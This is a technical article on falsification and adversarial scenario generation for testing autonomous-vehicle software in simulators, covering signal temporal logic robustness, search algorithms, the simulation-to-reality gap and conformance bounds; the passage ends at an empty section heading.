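# Adversarial scenario generation against simulators used for autonomous vehicle safety

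## Driving software, simulators and failures that mislead

Adversarial scenario generation tests an automated vehicle's driving software by connecting it to a simulator, a program that computes what the vehicle, its sensors and the other road users do next. A search algorithm or a trained adversary then varies the situation until the software does something it should not, such as running into a pedestrian. The driving software is the *system under test*, and the vehicle it drives, simulated or real, is the *ego vehicle*. A *scenario* is a road situation with its participants and their behaviour over time. Testers often reduce a scenario to a few adjustable numbers, such as the ego vehicle's speed, how far ahead a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the pedestrian's walking speed.

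Simulated tests injure nobody, and a computer can run thousands of them. But the simulator's model of the road may be wrong, so engineers who find a crash have to work out whether the fault lies in the car or in the simulator. A result with no crashes is harder to interpret, because the simulator can also miss crashes that would happen on a real road.

### What driving software does

Many driving systems split the work into stages. *Perception* turns camera images, radar echoes and laser range measurements from lidar into a list of objects and road markings. *Localisation* estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving. *Prediction* estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds. *Planning* picks a path and a speed, and *control* converts these into steering, braking and acceleration commands. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl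 and colleagues, 2026) describes both modular designs of this kind and *end-to-end* designs, which replace some or all stages with a learned mapping from sensor readings to driving decisions.

Mistakes pass from stage to stage. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the left, planning can choose a path that would be sensible only if the cyclist were really there. Mistakes also feed back. When the car brakes late, the next camera image shows the cyclist closer, and the software has to respond to a situation that its own error produced. A test that keeps this feedback is called a *closed-loop test*. Replaying a fixed recording to the software is not a closed-loop test, because the recording stays the same whatever the software does.

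A self-driving car is a *cyber-physical system*, meaning software and physical equipment that interact over time. Robots, aircraft and planetary rovers are others, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats testing them all as one problem. The software, called the *controller*, repeatedly reads measurements and issues commands. A simple example is cruise control, which reads the car's speed and adjusts the throttle. Corso and colleagues say such systems are hard to test partly because learned components can hide subtle flaws and the surroundings are partly random. They add that a failure is a whole sequence of events, so there are an enormous number of sequences to search, and very few of them end badly in a mature system.

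### Why road mileage cannot settle it

One alternative to simulation is to drive the real car and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take. If a car gets through each mile without a fatality with probability $R$, it gets through $n$ miles with probability $R^n$. Showing with confidence $C$ that the car is at least that reliable therefore requires $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$ miles without a fatality. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe would take 275 million fatality-free miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

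That figure assumes a flawless record. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly the RAND figure. By its own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. But Waymo still lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on fatalities alone, and does not report one. The total also combines many software releases, and the cities where it operates get little or no snow. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*,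 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

A more basic difficulty is that a company has to judge a new software release before it carries passengers, so most of its road miles come after the decision. Waymo makes that judgement through its own approval process and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy, and then uses the road figures as a check. The evidence for the decision has to come largely from sources other than road driving, and simulation is the cheapest.

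### What a simulator computes

A simulator holds a *state*: the position and speed of everything in the scene, and perhaps the weather and the road surface. At each tick of its clock it works out what the sensors would register, passes this to the driving software, takes back a steering and braking command, and moves the ego vehicle and everyone else forward by a fraction of a second. Corso and colleagues write one such step as

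$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state now and $x_t$ is a *disturbance*, the part that the adversary may choose. A disturbance could be a pedestrian's next step, another driver's lane change or noise on a sensor. The driving software has no symbol of its own here. It sits inside $f$, together with the vehicle and the surroundings. *Falsification* is the search for a series of disturbances that makes the run violate a written requirement, which testers commonly express in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The offending input and the run it produces are a *counterexample*.

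Simulators vary a lot in how much of the world $f$ contains, even in *software-in-the-loop* testing, where the real driving software runs in a simulated car and environment. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same emergency-braking scenario, with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, in two simulators. CARLA, the detailed one, generated lidar readings for the software to interpret and moved the car by rigid-body physics. The simple one gave the software the true positions of the obstacles, which ruled out perception errors, and moved the car by a *bicycle model*, which merges each pair of wheels into a single wheel. In its kinematic form, this model assumes the wheels roll exactly where they point, without sliding, so it can't simulate a skid on ice.

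These omissions let the simple simulator run the braking test 1.8 times as fast. In another of the study's set-ups, a highway lane change with a different pair of simulators, the factor was four. Such speedups matter in a search that needs thousands of runs, which is why testers keep using simulators they know are crude.

### Where a simulated failure comes from

Because $f$ includes both the software and its surroundings, a counterexample shows that the software, the simulated world and the requirement are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

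A failure in simulation may come from a fault in the driving software, which is what testers hope to find. If a planner misjudges the gap in front of a lorry, for example, it should misjudge the same gap in any adequate simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore counts a failure as *valid* if it recurs in all three of the simulators in the study, and as *invalid* if only some of them reproduce it. The study acknowledges that this rule is an assumption. It is unreliable when the simulators share an error, since three simulators that all assume dry asphalt can produce the same wrong result for a wet road.

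A failure can also be the simulator's fault, in which case the software would have coped on the road. The simulated pedestrians may look so unlike real ones that the perception network misses them, or the simulated brakes may respond more slowly than the real ones.

The written requirement can also be wrong, even when the person writing it has relevant expertise. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to translate plain English into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed should go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, *then* it stays above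 100 for the next 20 seconds, which is true even of a vehicle that never exceeds 100.

Every drive satisfies that formula, even one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the window, the "if" is false at that moment, which satisfies the formula. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the first 20 seconds satisfy the "then". No search could find a counterexample to the respondent's version, so a team that ran one would mistake the empty result for evidence that the car met the requirement. Replacing "if ... then" with "and" makes the formula match the English.

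Dokhanchi and colleagues describe a related problem that arises from the model and the requirement together. If every request must eventually be acknowledged, but a modelling error prevents any request from occurring, the model meets the requirement without ever being tested against it. Similarly, if a simulator's pedestrians never step off the kerb, every car meets a requirement to brake for pedestrians who do.

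A requirement can also be too strict. If the adversary may put a pedestrian two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the simulator will correctly compute a crash that no software could prevent. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) calls failures from invalid or unrealistic inputs *spurious*. Whether one blames the scenario or the requirement, someone has to write down the conditions under which a crash counts as a software failure.

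### False alarms and false confidence

Even if the requirement is right, the *reality gap*, which is the difference between a simulation and the corresponding real situation, can spoil a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of this gap, describe two ways this can happen. A simulator can produce failures that do not occur in reality, or it can miss failures that do. Comparing the simulated verdict (rows) with the real one (columns) gives four possible outcomes.

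| | Real vehicle crashes | Real vehicle avoids the crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash in simulation** | Genuine failure | False alarm |
| **No crash in simulation** | False confidence | Genuine pass |

According to *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), the report of a 2023 workshop, the gap between simulation and reality is at least partly responsible for faults that appear in the field after extensive simulation, and for simulated faults that are unlikely to occur in the field.

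False confidence is worse than a false alarm because it can put a dangerous car on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time and may tempt them to make a car overly cautious in order to satisfy a faulty simulator. Sorokin and colleagues rank the two errors the same way for a pair of simulators. They consider it more serious for the simulator that takes less compute to miss a failure than to report a false one.

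False alarms are also easier to find than cases of false confidence. A false alarm is among the crashes that the search returns, so a re-run on a real vehicle can expose it. A case of false confidence is among the passes, which usually far outnumber the crashes and which testers have little reason to re-run. A *simulator blind spot* is a set of conditions under which the simulator gives the wrong verdict and its users do not know it.

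### An illustrative case: braking on a wet road

The numbers here are invented for illustration, and they leave out reaction time. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and brakes as hard as the road surface allows. It stops in a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The simulator assumes dry asphalt, with $\mu = 0.8$, and the simulated car stops in 14.3 m. The real road is wet, with $\mu = 0.5$, and the real car needs 22.9 m.

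Both in the simulator and on the road, the car hits an obstacle 10 m away and stops in time for one 40 m away. At 20 m, the simulated car stops with 5.7 m to spare, but the real car is still travelling at about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle. The simulator's friction value is wrong in all three cases, but it changes the verdict only when the obstacle is between 14.3 m and 22.9 m away. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out more generally that a smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality does not by itself show that the verdicts agree.

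A search for crashes in this simulator returns obstacles nearer than 14.3 m but misses those between 14.3 m and 22.9 m, where the simulated car stops and a real one would crash. If a careful team tests every reported crash on a track with the same wet surface, each one recurs. The team has a false-alarm rate of zero and may well decide to trust the simulator, although the simulator is wrong for more than a fifth of all distances between 0 and 40 m.

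The near misses could only partly have warned the team. An obstacle at 15 m leaves a simulated gap of 0.7 m, which a cautious tester would check, but an obstacle at 22 m leaves 7.7 m, which looks like a comfortable pass. The team could require a buffer of 8.6 m, but they would already have to know the friction error to choose that number. The buffer they need also grows with the square of the speed, reaching 34 m at 30 m/s.

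Swapping the two friction values makes the simulator too pessimistic, and it then produces false alarms across the same 8.6 m strip. Track testing would reveal those false alarms, but detecting false confidence requires a fact from outside the simulator, such as a measured stopping distance on a wet road.

The same difficulty arises wherever the safety case for an AI system rests on a model of the world, as in proposals for "guaranteed-safe" AI. Can an adversarial search find flaws in that model, or only flaws the system would have if the model were right? If the search needs a source of truth besides the model, to what extent has anyone supplied one?

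## How falsification searches a model for failures

Falsification tools compute a *robustness value* for each simulation run. It measures the margin by which the run satisfies the requirement, and it is negative when the run violates it. Testers need this number because a simulator that reports only "crash" or "no crash" gives the same result for a run that nearly failed as for one that was never in danger, so passing runs don't show where to look next. In temporal logic, as Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) note in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, a formula that barely holds and one that holds comfortably both evaluate to "true", which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow.

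### Signal temporal logic and its robustness value

Testers often use *signal temporal logic* (STL), a temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. Its smallest formulas are *predicates*, inequalities of the form $h(s(t)) \ge 0$, where $s(t)$ holds the values of all the signals at time $t$. For example, "speed is at most 120" becomes $120 - \text{speed}(t) \ge 0$. STL joins predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time. $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("always") means $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("eventually") means it holds at some moment in that window. $\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$ ("until") means $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some moment in the window and $\varphi_1$ holds up to then.

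The robustness value $\rho(\varphi, s, t)$ follows the structure of the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\, s, t) &= h(s(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, s, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, s, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\, s, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, s, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, s, t)\big) \\
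\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, s, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s, t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, s, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s, t') \\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2,\, s, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, s, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,t']} \rho(\varphi_1, s, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" fails as soon as either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the window, which is why it also takes a minimum. "Or" and "eventually" need only one success, so they take the maximum. (Strictly, the rules for time use the infimum and supremum, which also cover values that a signal approaches without reaching.)

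### A worked example: at most 120 for 20 seconds

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the rules with a standard benchmark, a model of a car with an automatic transmission. The model runs in Simulink, a graphical program for simulating dynamic systems. The adversary plays the driver: it sets the throttle, between 0 and 100, and the brake, between 0 and 325. The car starts at rest, and the model computes its speed, engine speed and gear for 50 seconds. The requirement, which the benchmark labels AT1, is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

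$$\varphi_{\text{AT1}} = G_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120), \qquad \rho = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} \text{speed}(t)$$

A throttle signal is a curve with infinitely many points, so the search needs a shorter description of it. In this set-up the input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over the 50 seconds, and a smooth curve through each set fills the gaps. Every possible drive is then a list of ten numbers. Two such lists give these results:

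| Throttle at 0, 8.3, 16.7, 25, 33.3, 41.7 and 50 s | Brake | Highest speed in the first 20 s | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 throughout | 119.58 | +0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 throughout | 120.21 | −0.21 |

With the first input, the throttle starts to fall after the third setting, so the car spends the last 3.3 seconds of the window at less than full power. It passes 120 shortly after the 20-second mark, when the requirement no longer applies. With the second input, the throttle stays fully open and the car reaches 120.21 at 20 seconds. The second input is a counterexample because it lies within the allowed ranges and its run breaks the requirement. It would count as one however small the violation, but the margin matters for conclusions about a real car, since one that ran 0.3 slower than the model would pass.

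### Falsification as minimisation

With a robustness value in hand, falsification becomes the problem

$$\min_{x}\ \rho(\varphi, f(x), 0)$$

where $x$ is the whole input, $f$ is the simulator, which turns the input into a run, and the 0 means that the formula applies from the start of the run. The search can stop at the first negative value. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, lay out the loop. A generator turns a list of parameters into an input signal, the simulator computes the run, and a monitor computes its robustness value. If the value is positive, an optimiser proposes new parameters and the loop repeats.

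The min and max rules make this function awkward to minimise because they put kinks in it. Suppose a requirement limits both vehicle speed and engine speed, and a tester opens the throttle a little further on each run. The robustness value falls with the vehicle-speed margin while that margin is the smaller one. When the engine-speed margin becomes smaller, the value follows that instead, and its slope changes abruptly. The slope also changes abruptly when the worst moment of the run moves from one peak in the signal to another. Gear changes can add jumps in the robustness value, since opening the throttle slightly further may trigger a shift.

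The robustness function is also flat in some directions. In AT1, the throttle settings at 41.7 and 50 seconds come too late to affect the verdict, so changing them does not change the robustness value. The function usually has many local minima, most of which are not below zero. Testers who treat the simulator as a black box cannot compute the gradient, so they mostly use methods that need only the function's value at each point they try.

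### Searches over whole inputs

*Simulated annealing* takes a random walk through the space of inputs. From the current input $x$ it proposes a nearby input $x'$, runs the simulation, and moves there with probability

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,(\rho(x') - \rho(x))\big)$$

or with certainty if $x'$ has the lower robustness value. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the current value is 10. The walk then accepts a step up to 12 about 37% of the time, and a step up to 20 less than 1% of the time. These occasional uphill steps let the walk climb out of a valley that has no failure in it, and testers can raise $\beta$ over time to make the walk pickier. To keep proposals within the allowed ranges, Corso and colleagues describe a "hit and run" step, which draws a random direction, works out how far one can go in it before leaving the box, and picks a random distance within that range.

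*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) works with a group of candidate inputs instead of a single one. It draws the group from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates every candidate, and moves the centre of the distribution towards those with the lowest values. It also stretches the distribution along the directions that brought improvement before drawing the next group. Corso and colleagues call it effective for global optimisation, whereas Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, class it with the local methods, which use few simulations but often get stuck in a poor local minimum.

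*Bayesian optimisation* spends more computation on choosing each input, which pays off when a simulation is slow. It fits a *surrogate model*, a cheap approximation of the expensive function, to all the runs so far. The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a predicted robustness value $Y(x)$ for every untried input together with an uncertainty. The next input is often the one with the greatest *expected improvement*,

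$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\rho^* - Y(x),\, 0)\big]$$

where $\rho^*$ is the lowest value so far. Suppose $\rho^*$ is 5. An input with a prediction of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of only 0.04. One with a prediction of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 1.19, so the algorithm tries it first, even though its predicted value is worse. After the simulation, the surrogate takes in the new result and the cycle starts again. Gaussian processes cope badly with many dimensions and many data points, and Corso and colleagues describe several workarounds, including one that keeps a coarse model of the whole space and separate, finer models of promising regions.

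Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replace the numerical optimiser with a large language model. Its prompt includes the formula, the names of the signals and the results of the last ten runs. Before the first simulation, a numerical optimiser has no results to guide its choice of inputs, but a language model can use the words "throttle" and "speed" to suggest full throttle.

### Searches that build a failure step by step

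All these methods choose an entire input before running it, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Tree search* builds the input piece by piece and reuses beginnings that look promising. The best-known version, the *rapidly exploring random tree*, starts with one node, the initial state of the simulation. In each round, the algorithm picks a random target state, finds the node closest to it, looks for a disturbance that pushes the simulation from that node towards the target, and adds the resulting state as a new node. The tree spreads into unvisited regions, and the search succeeds if a branch reaches a failure.

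The version called Las Vegas tree search is based on the hunches that the input should change no more often than necessary and that extreme values are more likely than moderate ones to cause failures. The AT1 counterexample fits both, because it keeps the throttle fully open throughout.

Growing a tree requires returning the simulation to earlier states. If the simulator can't restore a state directly, the algorithm has to replay the branch from the beginning each time, which works only when the same inputs always produce the same run. Reinforcement learning handles randomness better because it doesn't need to return to an exact earlier state. It trains a policy, a rule that picks each disturbance from the current state.

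### Learning a small copy of the simulator

*Automata learning* builds a simplified copy of the system and searches that. The tool FalCAuN, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe it, first divides time, inputs and outputs into coarse steps. Throttle, for example, might be only high or low. It then queries the system to build a *Mealy machine*, a finite set of states in which each input determines the output and the next state. This machine is small enough for a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible path, to look for a sequence of inputs that breaks the requirement. Because the machine is only an approximation, the tool has to run that sequence in the full simulator. If the failure doesn't occur there, the learner can use the mismatch to correct the machine.

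Other tools, such as ARIsTEO, follow a similar cycle with surrogates that predict numbers. The surrogate approximates the simulator roughly as the simulator approximates the road, but one simulation is enough to check a surrogate's prediction. When a counterexample found with the surrogate fails to reproduce in the simulator, that result can be used to correct the surrogate. The search has no similar check of the simulator against the road.

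### Local descent

If the model's equations are available, the search can calculate which way to move. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) uses the fact that the robustness value is a minimum, so one predicate at one moment, the *critical time* $t^*$, determines it in each run. In both AT1 runs, the critical time is 20 seconds and the predicate is the speed limit. Reducing the robustness value then becomes the simpler problem of pushing the signal at $t^*$ towards the forbidden region.

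Let $t^*$ be the moment when the signal is closest to the forbidden region. To choose how to change the input, the search multiplies the direction that would move the signal towards that region fastest by the *sensitivity* of the signal at $t^*$ to small changes in the starting state and the input. A small enough change in the resulting direction is certain to lower the robustness value. It brings the signal closer to the forbidden region at $t^*$, and the robustness value cannot exceed the distance at $t^*$ because it is the smallest distance over the whole run.

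Descent reaches only the nearest local minimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine it with simulated annealing, which chooses where to start. The method also assumes that the system is deterministic, that all its states are observable, and that nearby runs go through the same sequence of modes. A run that only just triggers a gear change breaks the last assumption, because nearby runs may not change gear. The 2018 method needs the system's equations, though Yaghoubi and Fainekos had earlier approximated the descent direction for smooth systems directly from Simulink models.

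### When one signal hides another

Requirements often combine signals with different units. One requirement in Eddeland and colleagues' work limits engine speed to 5,000 rpm and, in the higher gears, vehicle speed to 200 km/h. Suppose a run reaches 150 km/h and 4,000 rpm. The margins are 50 and 1,000, and the robustness value is the smaller of the two, 50. Another input produces the same 150 km/h but takes the engine to 4,940 rpm, within about 1% of its limit. The margins are now 50 and 60, so the robustness value is still 50. In this situation, known as the *scale problem*, the search is guided only by a value that doesn't show that the second run is much closer to a failure.

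Testers can correct for this by dividing each signal by its range, but they may not know the range in advance. Corso and colleagues describe a method that keeps a separate robustness value for each signal and chooses which value to reduce next with a *bandit algorithm*, which divides trials among several options while learning which work best. The tool ForeSee extends this idea by using a tree search to decide which parts of the formula to measure as numbers and reducing the rest to true or false.

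Even the wording of a requirement changes the robustness value. Eddeland and colleagues point out that two logically equivalent ways of writing a conditional need not give the same number. Take a rule that the speed must stay below 50 km/h in gears below third, and below 200 km/h otherwise, and a car doing 20 km/h in second gear. One version of the rule reads "either the gear is below third and the speed is below 50, or the gear is third or higher and the speed is below 200". Its robustness value is

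$$\max\big(\min(1, 30),\ \min(-1, 180)\big) = 1$$

because the gear is only one step below third. The other version reads "if the gear is below third, the speed is below 50, and if not, it is below 200". An "if A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the value is

$$\min\big(\max(-1, 30),\ \max(1, 180)\big) = 30$$

Under the first wording, the value stays at 1 while the car accelerates from 20 to 49 km/h in second gear, so the search gets no sign that it is approaching a violation. Eddeland and colleagues tried replacing the minimum with an additive rule, in which both parts of an "and" contribute to the result. Which rule worked better depended on the model and the requirement.

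The standard value can also ignore timing. If an airbag must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking, one that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99 get the same value, although the second is almost too late. Akazaki and Hasuo added operators that average over the time window, so an earlier opening scores higher. This made falsification several times faster for some kinds of requirement, but it also made the formula more complicated.

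### S-TaLiRo, Breach, and VerifAI with Scenic

S-TaLiRo and Breach are the two established toolboxes for falsification, and both work on Simulink models. The tester supplies a model, a formula and ranges for the inputs, and the tool repeatedly runs simulation, monitoring and optimisation. S-TaLiRo uses metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL. Along with the robustness value, it reports the critical time and predicate, which local descent requires. It has a Python counterpart, Ψ-TaLiRo.

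Writing the formula is itself difficult. Eddeland and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo Car, built a converter that produces formulas from Simulink blocks, for engineers who prefer to draw their requirements. A literal conversion of a simple ten-second speed limit, sampled every hundredth of a second, produced a formula of more than 31,000 characters, so the converter also recognises common patterns and translates them into short formulas.

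A street scene needs a richer description than the throttle curve used to test a transmission. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over arrangements of objects and road users, along with constraints that every arrangement must meet. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, draws test cases from the program, runs each one in a simulator and computes a robustness value. It then records the case in a "safe" or "error" table, and testers can look for clusters in each.

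In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to test a car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and goes on. The Scenic program varies three numbers: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. VerifAI can use optimisers, but the team had it sample at random. With so few parameters, they could plot the safe and unsafe cases and pick representatives of each to try on a test track.

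### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search that uses up its simulations without finding a counterexample does not by itself prove that none exists. Pedrielli and colleagues explain that an optimiser is fast because it concentrates its runs where robustness looks low, so it may leave large regions almost untested. It would miss a failure in a narrow region of low robustness far from those runs.

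Plain random sampling is slower but supports a statistical claim. Corso and colleagues give a bound for the case in which $N$ independent random runs produce no failure:

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}$$

Here $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the true probability of failure and $p_0$ is the highest acceptable one. To get the right-hand side down to 5% for $p_0 = 1\%$, a tester needs 18,445 runs. The bound is loose for rare failures. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles also works for simulated runs and requires only 299. For a failure rate of one in a million, it requires about three million. Each failure probability is relative to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the Scenic program makes hesitant pedestrians more common than they are on the street, the failure rate reflects that excess.

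Part-X, the algorithm that gives Pedrielli and colleagues' paper its title, tries to get a statistical statement out of a directed search:

1. It starts with the whole box of possible inputs, runs a few simulations spread across it, and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values.
2. It chooses further inputs by expected improvement, which pulls the runs towards likely failures.
3. From the fitted model it estimates a pessimistic lower limit and an optimistic upper limit for the robustness value in the region.
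4. If the lower limit is above zero, it classifies the region as satisfying the requirement. If the upper limit is below zero, it classifies the region as violating it.
5. Otherwise it cuts the region into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension and repeats the process in each, with a separate Gaussian process for every part.

The algorithm keeps sampling the classified regions and reopens one if new results contradict its label. It stops when the simulations run out or when every region is either labeled or too small to divide. It then estimates the probability that a failure exists somewhere in the box and the share of the box's volume that violates the requirement. Testers can also give it the runs from another tool to measure how well that tool covered the space.

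These estimates assume that the robustness value is locally continuous, meaning it can jump between regions but can't be erratic everywhere, and that the Gaussian processes describe it reasonably well. They also assume that the system is deterministic. Fremont and colleagues note that some industrial simulators and driving software are not, so the same settings can give different runs. The volume is a share of possible settings, and it equals a probability of failure only if every setting is equally likely. Most importantly, the estimates apply only to the system that produced the runs, so if that was a simulator, a 1% chance of a remaining failure means a 1% chance of a failure in the simulator.

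### When a simulated margin carries over to the real vehicle

The robustness value from simulation can be used to estimate the real vehicle's robustness if the difference between their signals has a known bound. Let $s$ be the signals in simulation and $s'$ the signals of the real vehicle under the same input, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the predicates change no faster than the signals, so that $|h(s(t)) - h(s'(t))| \le \varepsilon$. The AT1 predicate meets this condition because $120 - \text{speed}$ changes by exactly as much as the speed does. Under these two assumptions, the simulated and real robustness values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any formula.

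The proof goes through the rules one at a time. For a single predicate the claim is the assumption itself. A "not" flips the sign of both values and leaves their difference the same size. For an "and", call the simulated values of the two parts $a$ and $b$ and the real ones $a'$ and $b'$. By the previous steps, $a \le a' + \varepsilon$ and $b \le b' + \varepsilon$. The smaller of $a$ and $b$ is therefore no greater than either $a' + \varepsilon$ or $b' + \varepsilon$, which gives

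$$\min(a, b) \le \min(a', b') + \varepsilon$$

Swapping the roles of simulation and reality gives the inequality in the other direction. The same argument works for a maximum and for any number of terms, including every moment in a time window, so it covers "always", "eventually" and "until". The result is

$$|\rho(\varphi, s, t) - \rho(\varphi, s', t)| \le \varepsilon$$

If the simulated robustness value is above $\varepsilon$, the real value is positive, so the pass is not a case of false confidence. If it is below $-\varepsilon$, the failure is not a false alarm. Between these bounds, the simulation cannot show whether the real vehicle would pass or fail. In the AT1 example, both verdicts would be confirmed with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, the near miss would be confirmed, since its margin is 0.42, but the counterexample would not. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, neither would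 be. The 8.6 m buffer in the wet-road example follows the same rule, with $\varepsilon$ = 8.6 m.

A predicate that changes faster than its signals needs a margin larger than the signal error. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) defines $K_h(\delta)$ as the most that a predicate's value can change when each signal shifts by up to $\delta$. In one of its examples, $\alpha_1 + 10\alpha_2 > 3$, shifting both signals by $\delta$ can change the left-hand side by $11\delta$, so the safe margin is 11 times the signal error.

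### Allowing for shifts in time

Comparing two runs moment by moment can turn a small timing difference into a large error. Suppose the engine speed drops from 4,500 to 3,000 rpm at a gear change, and the real gearbox changes gear a tenth of a second later than the simulated one. For that tenth of a second the signals differ by 1,500 rpm, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1,500 and the transfer result is useless, even though most engineers would call the model excellent. Shifting one whole run by a fixed amount does not solve this if some events come early and others late.

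The *Skorokhod distance* allows the timeline to stretch and shrink. A *retiming* $r$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function that matches each moment of one run to a moment of the other, so events may come earlier or later but always in the same order. Deshmukh and colleagues define the distance as

$$d(s, s') = \inf_{r}\ \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t) - t|,\ \ \sup_t \|s(r(t)) - s'(t)\|\Big)$$

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference in value that remains after the shift. The distance is the smallest result over all possible retimings. In the gearbox example it is about 0.1, if the runs otherwise agree. Because the formula compares seconds with rpm, testers first scale each quantity according to how much error in it they consider serious.

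Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one run satisfies a formula, any run within a Skorokhod distance of $\delta$ from it satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxation loosens every predicate by $K_h(\delta)$ and every time limit by $2\delta$, since each end of an interval can move by $\delta$. When $\delta$ is 0.1, a deadline of 10 seconds becomes 10.2 seconds, and a condition that had to hold for 20 seconds has to hold for only 19.8.

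To ensure that the real car meets the original requirement, testers can therefore impose a stricter one in simulation. With $\delta = 0.1$, a simulated speed of at most 119.9 for 20.2 seconds guarantees a real speed of at most 120 for 20 seconds. The extra time matters for the AT1 near miss because the simulated car passes 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes, so a real car that followed the same speed curve slightly earlier could break the limit.

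Engineers call this kind of closeness between two systems *conformance*, and they also measure it in other ways. A weaker measure requires only that every point in one run has a point in the other that is close in both time and value, which allows events to swap order. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) extends conformance to systems with randomness, in which one input can produce many different runs. It also discusses a task-specific measure, under which two systems can conform with respect to a requirement even if their trajectories are very different. This measure is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the systems conform with respect to any other requirement.

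All of this depends on a trustworthy value for $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. Deshmukh and colleagues estimate the distance by running both systems on many inputs, with an optimiser searching for the inputs that maximise it. The largest distance found is a lower bound, because an untried input might separate the systems further, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Closed-loop driving makes an upper bound harder to establish. If a small error in a cyclist's simulated position leads the software to overtake in one run and brake in the other, the two runs soon diverge widely, even though the simulator was nearly right until then.

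## Competitions between falsification tools

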